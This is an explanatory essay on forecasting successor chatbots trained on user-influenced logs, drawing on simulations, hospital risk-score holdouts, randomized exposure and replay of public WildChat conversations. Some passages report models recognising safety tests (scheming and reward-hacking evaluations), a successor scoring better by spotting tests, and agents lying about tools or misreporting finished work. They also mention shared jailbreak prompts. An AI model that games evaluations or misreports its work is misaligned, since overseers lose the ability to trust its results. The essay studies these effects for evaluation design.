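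Corrêa and colleagues prove that fine-tuning on selected answers pushes a model in the same direction as a basic form of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each kept answer and 0 for each discarded one. Whoever selects the answers therefore sets a reward, even if nobody writes it down. In the experiment, this hidden reward was correctness, as the researchers intended. If people mostly save and share chatbot replies that flatter them, the hidden reward is flattery, and it may work against the developer's safety training. A forecaster who knew only the developer's official reward signals would miss this hidden reward.

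Errors in selection can also accumulate unnoticed. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes a loop in which a developer tests several proposed changes on a fresh sample in each generation and adopts the best one if it appears to be an improvement. Suppose every proposal lowers performance by one point, but random error makes the best one look like an improvement 30% of the time. Performance then falls by 0.3 points per generation on average, while the developer records a gain for every change adopted. Testing more proposals speeds up the decline, and using larger test samples slows it. A forecaster who extrapolated from the recorded gains would predict improvement when performance was in fact falling.

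### A model that learns from its users every night

A program can't check most conversations the way it can check the order of a stack of blocks. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) compared ways of deciding what a model should learn from its work, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Each model served simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", lasting from two weeks to a year.

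In most simulations, the model shopped on a simulated website and took a daily exam scored from 0 to 100. When the judge of the model's attempts knew the true outcome, the average score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, the average reached 55 after a week and then fell to 27 by the end of the second week. In a year-long version, where the model also received what the user had said, scores peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5, a decline that a forecast based on the first week would have missed.

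Kongsilp also used a separate model to judge attempts from the users' reactions. One version of this judge counted polite thanks as success. A user who had asked for shoes and received nothing might say, "thank you so much for trying", and the system would learn from the failed attempt as if it had succeeded. Three of the five lives with this judge collapsed to scores of 3 or less after learning from one to three such failures on the first night. The other two reached 55 and 57 by day 14. All five had the same design and differed only in their tasks and in chance events, so even someone who knew the system's rules completely could not have predicted which lives would fail.

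A more cautious judge accepted only clear approval. Four of the five lives it judged scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the lives judged by the true outcome. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of the attempts they learned from were failures. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the lives judged by the true outcome, but the study did not test whether that caused the decline.

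The model can also learn the wrong thing when the judge reads users correctly. In a customer-service test, customers couldn't see whether the agent had canceled a flight or changed an order, so they sincerely thanked it for failures. As a result, 80% of the lessons came from failed conversations, and the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Even when the model learned only from true successes, the rate fell to 13%. About three-quarters of those successes were airline tasks, and the model improved at airline tasks but got worse at the others.

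The models were tiny by current standards, and on the shopping site they mostly learned to complete a purchase instead of browsing until time ran out. A large chatbot trained on millions of conversations is unlikely to collapse because of three bad lessons. But the customer-service result depends less on size, since users of any chatbot may praise an answer they can't check.

### What the simulations assume about users

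Simulations are good at showing what is possible. A single simulated collapse shows that collapse can happen, and a single stable run shows that it isn't inevitable. They can also isolate causes, because researchers can rerun the same loop with one thing changed, as Corrêa and colleagues did when they removed selection. To forecast a particular successor, a developer would also need the simulated users to respond as the real ones will, and in each of these studies the researchers decided the response themselves:

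| Simulation | Human or real data after the start | Who selects outputs | How users respond to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | None, or 10% of the original data | Nobody | No users |
| Taori and Hashimoto | 20% or 50% of new examples | Nobody | Inputs never change |
| Ferbach and colleagues | None, or two-thirds | Users or a classifier | Preferences never change |
| Wei and colleagues | Between none and 90% | Users | Preferences move 1% toward the output each round |
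| Qiu and colleagues | No retraining | Nobody | Agents trust the expert as instructed |
| Corrêa and colleagues | None | A program | The same puzzles every time |
| Kongsilp | None | Various judges | Reactions follow a script or a simulated customer |

Developers can't determine how strong the feedback is by checking a simulation against the current log alone. They could adjust one simulation in which users come to expect flattery, and another in which users tire of it, until both reproduced the log exactly.

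Outsiders often don't know what share of a chatbot's training data comes from models, which they would need to know to choose a realistic λ. Simulations also usually follow only one model. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies the more realistic case where models unintentionally learn from one another's text. In that case, a successor could pick up habits from a competitor's model that don't appear in its own developer's logs.

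A developer can learn more from a simulation by running it with many assumptions about how users adapt. If flattery rises whether users adapt quickly, slowly or not at all, the developer can forecast the rise without knowing which is true. If flattery rises only when users adapt quickly, the developer knows to measure how fast they do. An experiment like the one with DALL-E could supply a first estimate of that speed.

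## Why is there little data free of the model's influence, and what can replace it?

Forecasters usually test a method by fitting it to part of their data and checking how well it predicts the rest. Passing this test on interaction logs is only weak evidence that the method will work for the successor, because the current model wrote the replies in both parts.

In the earlier flattery example, the current model scores 0.2 and users' reactions favor a score of 0.5. If the developer holds out a random tenth of the conversations for testing, reactions there will also favor about 0.5, so any method that has learned the average will pass the test. It will pass whether the feedback strength β is 0 or 0.9, although the model after the successor would score 0.5 in the first case and 0.77 in the second. Requests that users have stopped making are also missing from both the held-out tenth and the rest.

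Setting aside the most recent month of data is a slightly harder test, because it can reveal that users are changing while the model stays the same. But it can't show how users would respond to a different model.

### What a clean test would need

To measure the current model's influence on its users, a developer would need to compare two randomly chosen groups of people over the same period, one that used the model and one that the model had not affected in any way. To forecast how a successor it hasn't trained yet will turn out, the developer would also need two copies of that successor, one trained on the logs as planned and the other only on data that the current model had not influenced. Any difference between the copies would show what the logs had contributed.

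About half of US adults use chatbots, according to the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The other half are a poor guide to what regular users want, since many have presumably chosen not to use chatbots. A company can keep randomly chosen regular users away from its new model, but they can still pick up new habits from a competitor's chatbot.

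Users also copy prompts from one another. WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, contains many jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into writing what it would normally refuse to write. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren et al., 2024) reports that many of these were exact copies of prompts circulating online. The seven most prominent appeared 9,845 times in total.

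Copying makes the two groups more alike, so a comparison between them understates the model's effect. Suppose a new model leads its users to write prompts 20 words longer. If people in the other group see those prompts on social media and lengthen their own by 8 words, the measured difference is only 12 words.

### How much public text is still human?

Some of the web text a developer could use instead of user data also appears to be AI-written. Bestvater and colleagues ran an AI detector on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a web archive. Of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third. The latter figure covers only pages with a detectable publication date, about 10% to 15% of the total, and Pew Research Center cautions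 that these are not a random subset of the web.

The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages collected in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and most of those were probably false alarms. If the false-alarm rate hasn't changed, people wrote roughly a tenth of the pages that the detector now flags.

In samples from early 2026, the detector flagged about 9% of .com pages as AI-written, but about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. So a developer can still collect recent text written mostly by people, but university and government pages don't look much like conversations with a chatbot.

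A detector also can't remove a model's influence on human writers. Words that AI models overuse, such as "delve", have more than doubled in frequency since 2023 on pages published after ChatGPT's release. Word counts alone don't show how much of the increase comes from people who have picked up the style.

Text written before ChatGPT avoids most of these problems, and a developer can use it to test how well a model predicts human writing. But it doesn't show how people react when a modern chatbot flatters them, or what they ask an agent to do once it can handle a full day's work.

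### When successful treatment misleads a medical model

Hospitals have a similar problem with risk scores, which estimate a patient's chance of a bad outcome so that doctors can prevent it. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) examines a score for pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy complication that causes high blood pressure and can endanger mother and fetus. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks of its own, so doctors give it mainly to women with high scores.

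In a deliberately exaggerated example, a group of patients has a 60% risk of pre-eclampsia under ordinary care without the score. When the score identifies them, nearly all take aspirin and only 2% develop the condition. If the hospital then retrains the score on its latest records, the new score for such patients will be about 2%. Doctors then have no reason to give them extra attention, and may feel falsely reassured about women they would once have treated. The risk rises to perhaps 70%, which is worse than the 60% without a score.

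A chatbot developer would make the same mistake if they saw that goblins now rarely appear in the logs and so removed the instruction that told GPT-5.5 not to mention them.

A predictive score can also help cause the outcomes that appear to confirm it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical rule that denies patients a form of life support if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Certain transplant patients have a predicted chance of 9%, so they don't get the treatment and die. A model retrained on those deaths puts their chance at 0%. If the hospital tested the new model on records it had set aside, the prediction would look accurate, even if many of these patients could have survived with treatment.

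The damage can be large after a single update. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated it with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions (ACP Internist, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023). After one retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly did not flag. The researchers held sensitivity at 90%, so the model still had to catch nine in ten deaths (HealthDay, *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting*).

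In another of the team's simulations, the hospital first used a model that predicted kidney injury, then built a new one to predict deaths. The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, even though it had never been used and so could not have affected its own training data. Likewise, a chatbot developer can't get clean data just by excluding its own model's conversations, because competitors' models have influenced the same users.

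Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout, a random set of patients whose doctors don't see the score. These patients receive ordinary care, so their records still show the 60% risk, and the hospital retrains the model on those records alone. Patients who had a score but went untreated can't replace the holdout, because the score helped determine who went untreated.

A small holdout makes the next score inaccurate for everyone, while a large one leaves more people without the score's benefit. For the pre-eclampsia score, the researchers estimate that a holdout of around 10,000 people would minimize cases over time.

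Doctors combine a model's score with their own judgment, and hospitals rarely record how much the score affected a decision. Chatbot developers have better records, because their logs contain the exact reply each user saw. But hospitals can use the care patients received before the score existed as a baseline. Chatbot developers can only compare one model with another, because nobody can observe how users would react to a chatbot's replies without a chatbot.

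### What a developer can use instead

Each of the available substitutes removes part of the current model's influence or measures part of it:

| Substitute | What it can measure | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping random users on an older model | How much users would have changed without the new model | The older model's own influence | Some users go without improvements |
| Randomly assigning models or replies | The effect on the people who get them | Effects that spread between users or take longer than the trial | Disruption to the product |
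| Small deliberate variations in behavior | Response to slight changes in a trait | Response to large changes | Very large numbers of users |
| Fixed prompts | Differences between models' replies | Changes in what users ask | Prompts go out of date |
| Forecasts registered before release | Whether a forecasting method works | Why a forecast failed | One test per release |

Keeping some users on an older model helps separate feedback from drift, which can't be done with a sequence of logs. In the earlier example, the first two models scored 0.2 and 0.5 for flattery, and users' reactions favored scores of 0.5 and then 0.65. That rise could come from feedback or from new users who enjoy flattery.

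A random group that stayed on the first model would show how much of the 0.15 rise the new model caused, as long as the product attracted the same mix of new users to both groups. If that group's reactions still favor 0.5 in the second period, the new model caused all of it, so β is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5. If they also favor 0.65, β is 0. If they favor 0.6, β is about 0.17.

The developer has to choose the group at random. If it lets people choose to keep the old model, the group will be made up of people who like that model. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) describes the same risk of bias among patients who volunteer for a holdout. A hospital can balance the volunteers by age or sex, but not by characteristics it hasn't recorded.

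### Randomizing what users see

Recommender systems provide the largest public example of random exposure. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app that had more than 300 million daily users. For about two weeks, each time the app recommended a list of videos to a selected user, it randomly determined whether to replace one video with another drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. The dataset contains about 1.19 million of these random exposures and 322 million ordinary recommendations. Two earlier datasets in which people rated randomly chosen items had 54,000 and 4,640 such ratings.

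The random videos show how people react to videos the recommender would not have chosen. But Kuaishou's ordinary recommendations had already influenced their tastes, and kept influencing them between the random videos. The dataset also leaves out everyone who saw fewer than ten random videos, which cut the number of selected users from more than 200,000 to 27,285. Those who remained probably used the app more than most.

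A developer cannot simply pick a chatbot's replies at random, because there is no fixed catalog to pick from and a random string of words would not be informative. The developer can instead assign each user a model at random. Jin and Syrgkanis proved that combining such an experiment with replay can identify how good each tested model is, but they note that these experiments stay small because they disrupt people's use of the product.

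Assigning whole companies or towns to a model, instead of individuals, would keep more of the copying between users inside each group. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest trials of this kind for intensive-care models, with hospitals or units as the groups, but warn that a trial can take several years, by which time the model may be out of date. Assigning groups also provides less independent evidence. If everyone at a company picks up the same habits, 20 companies of 5,000 employees provide little more information than 20 people would.

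A less disruptive option is to vary one behavior slightly, for example by making some users' replies a little more flattering. Bing similarly randomized the minimum score for ads, though across page views instead of users. Small variations have small effects, which take many users to detect. Suppose β is 0.5 and individual users' reactions have a standard deviation of 1. If two groups' models differ by 0.2 in flattery, the average reaction differs by 0.1, and the developer needs about 1,600 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the models differ by 0.02, the developer needs about 160,000 in each group.

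A large chatbot company has enough users for either version. But the result applies only near the current model's behavior, and the developer has to plan the variation in advance and record who received what. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues argue that companies need to rethink their usual data collection, because an analyst can't recover a model's effect on people if nobody logged what the model predicted for them.

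### Fixed prompts and registered forecasts

If a developer gives every model the same prompts, any difference in the results must come from the models, the grader or chance, not from changes in users' requests. But a fixed prompt set gradually stops resembling what people ask, and models can often identify it as a test.

Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2's written reasoning discussed how it was being overseen or graded. It did so in 0.12% of real conversations, compared with 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests for reward hacking. The rate was lower in tests of ability, at 0.84% on one set of research questions. A fixed set of safety tests may therefore show how a model behaves when it recognizes a test, and a successor that is better at recognizing tests could score better without behaving better in real use.

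Developers can also test a forecasting method by registering its forecasts before release and scoring them afterward, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. The outcomes then include all the effects of feedback on users during the measurement period. Williams and colleagues argue that safety evaluations "should be forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses".

A scorecard fills up slowly because each release provides only one test. In the registered comparison for GPT-5.4, replay correctly predicted the direction of all four large changes, but coin flips would also get all four right one time in 16.

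Acting on a forecast can also make it look wrong. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors treat the patients it flags, their blood pressure stays up, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. Similarly, if a developer uses a replay to forecast that a candidate will lie about its tools three times as often, then fixes the problem before release, the original forecast will look wrong. The developer should register a new forecast for the repaired version and exclude the old one from the score.

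### What outsiders can learn from WildChat

Only the developer can use most of these substitutes, but outside auditors can replay public conversations.

The WildChat forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. If a behavior occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical WildChat forecast would be about 24 or 4 times. That is accurate enough to tell common problems from rare ones. But the forecasts were right about which of two models was better only 63.9% of the time, so they are weak evidence that a new model has improved.

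In a companion study that also included GPT-5 and the older o3, Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat could reveal a failure specific to one model. GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often in replayed WildChat conversations as in real use, although the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models in the original conversations had not done this. Individual forecasts could still be far off, and the researchers needed a margin of about 11-fold in either direction to cover 95% of them.

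WildChat predicted least accurately for six behaviors that the researchers linked to agents, such as lying about tools and misreporting whether work was finished. They report errors about 37 times as large for these behaviors as for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across eight kinds of misalignment, which include all six, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A gap is plausible, however, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools. In the sample that Sheahan and Carroll replayed, about two-thirds of conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

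Auditors also usually can't see a model's full written reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from their grader, the average error for misalignment rose from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error for concealing uncertainty roughly tripled, which is unsurprising because a grader often needs the reasoning to know that the model was unsure.

WildChat is free of GPT-5.4's influence but not of other models' influence. GPT-3.5 wrote the replies in 76% of its conversations, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. Zhao and colleagues found that in April and May 2023, the chatbots' messages were toxic more often than the users' messages. After June the reverse was true, a change they attribute mainly to an OpenAI model update on June 27. Prefixes from before and after that date therefore contain different model behavior, even though they come from the same service.

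This influence may have a limited effect on a replay because about 59% of WildChat conversations contain only one exchange. In those, the prefix is just the user's opening message, with no earlier reply to influence what follows. The old models could still have affected what people thought worth asking.

WildChat's users are unusual too. Zhao and colleagues gave them free, anonymous access in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. In a sample of English conversations, 62% fell into a category that covers creative writing and general assistance, and only 7% were about coding. The users were also twice as likely as those in another large public collection to write messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged.

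Another problem is that developers can train on public conversations. Zhao and colleagues, who created WildChat, fine-tuned a model on it to show that it makes good training data. An auditor who replays WildChat conversations through a new model often can't tell whether the model was already trained on them.

Public data allows comparisons between companies, which no developer can make with its own logs. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 look for misaligned replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and both measures ranked those models in almost the same order. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but o3 is also from OpenAI. They had no real-world rates for the other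 companies' models, so only those companies could check whether the forecasts were right.

Sheahan and Carroll call for newer public collections that include long tasks with tools, and for developers to check these collections against private data. The models people were using at the time would still influence such a collection, so someone would have to keep replacing it.

### Objections to holdouts

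The main ethical objection is that a holdout denies some people a better product for the benefit of others. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives are worse, because without a holdout everyone gets an inaccurate score, while a holdout limits the harm to the people in it. Chislett and colleagues agree that every option has drawbacks, whether a hospital stops updating its score, updates it naively or uses a holdout. But they don't think a greater total benefit always justifies a holdout.

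The researchers compare two real systems. One estimates a Scottish patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors have plenty of other information and time to act, so a holdout, in which some of them don't see the score, would probably do little harm. The other system checks hospital patients for signs of sepsis every 15 minutes, and a missed warning could be fatal. The researchers consider a holdout for that system indefensible, even with the patients' consent.

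By the same reasoning, a chatbot company could justify keeping some users on an older writing style, but not on a version that encourages people in a crisis to act on impulse. Holdouts tend to be hardest to justify where they would be most valuable. Chislett and colleagues expect an inaccurate score to do more harm where going without a score is more dangerous.

If the hospital asks for consent, it gets volunteers, who may not represent other patients, but if it doesn't ask, patients lose a choice and may lose trust in the health service when they find out. Randomly assigning whole hospitals or regions gives neighbors the same care, but it makes the quality of care depend on where someone lives. Kuaishou inserted its random videos without telling users, which is easier to defend when the risk is a dull video than when it is bad medical advice from a chatbot.

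The objection is weaker when nobody knows whether the new version is better. Chislett and colleagues assume that an accurate score helps patients, so patients in the holdout can expect to do worse. It is harder to predict whether a chatbot update will help users. OpenAI's GPT-4o update did well in tests, but the company withdrew it in April 2025, and a group kept on the older version would have been better off.

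Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid holdouts. Gao and colleagues note that experiments on live users take time and money and can reduce engagement. They kept the probability of inserting a random video secret to avoid revealing how Kuaishou's recommender works. An AI company with a holdout would have to keep servers running for the old model and explain to some customers why they can't have the new one.

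A small holdout limits these drawbacks. For a chatbot with 100 million users, a holdout of 100,000 is one person in a thousand. The company could also rotate people through the group so that nobody waits long for an improvement. But if each person spends only a month in the holdout, the company can't measure how a year with the new model affects its users.
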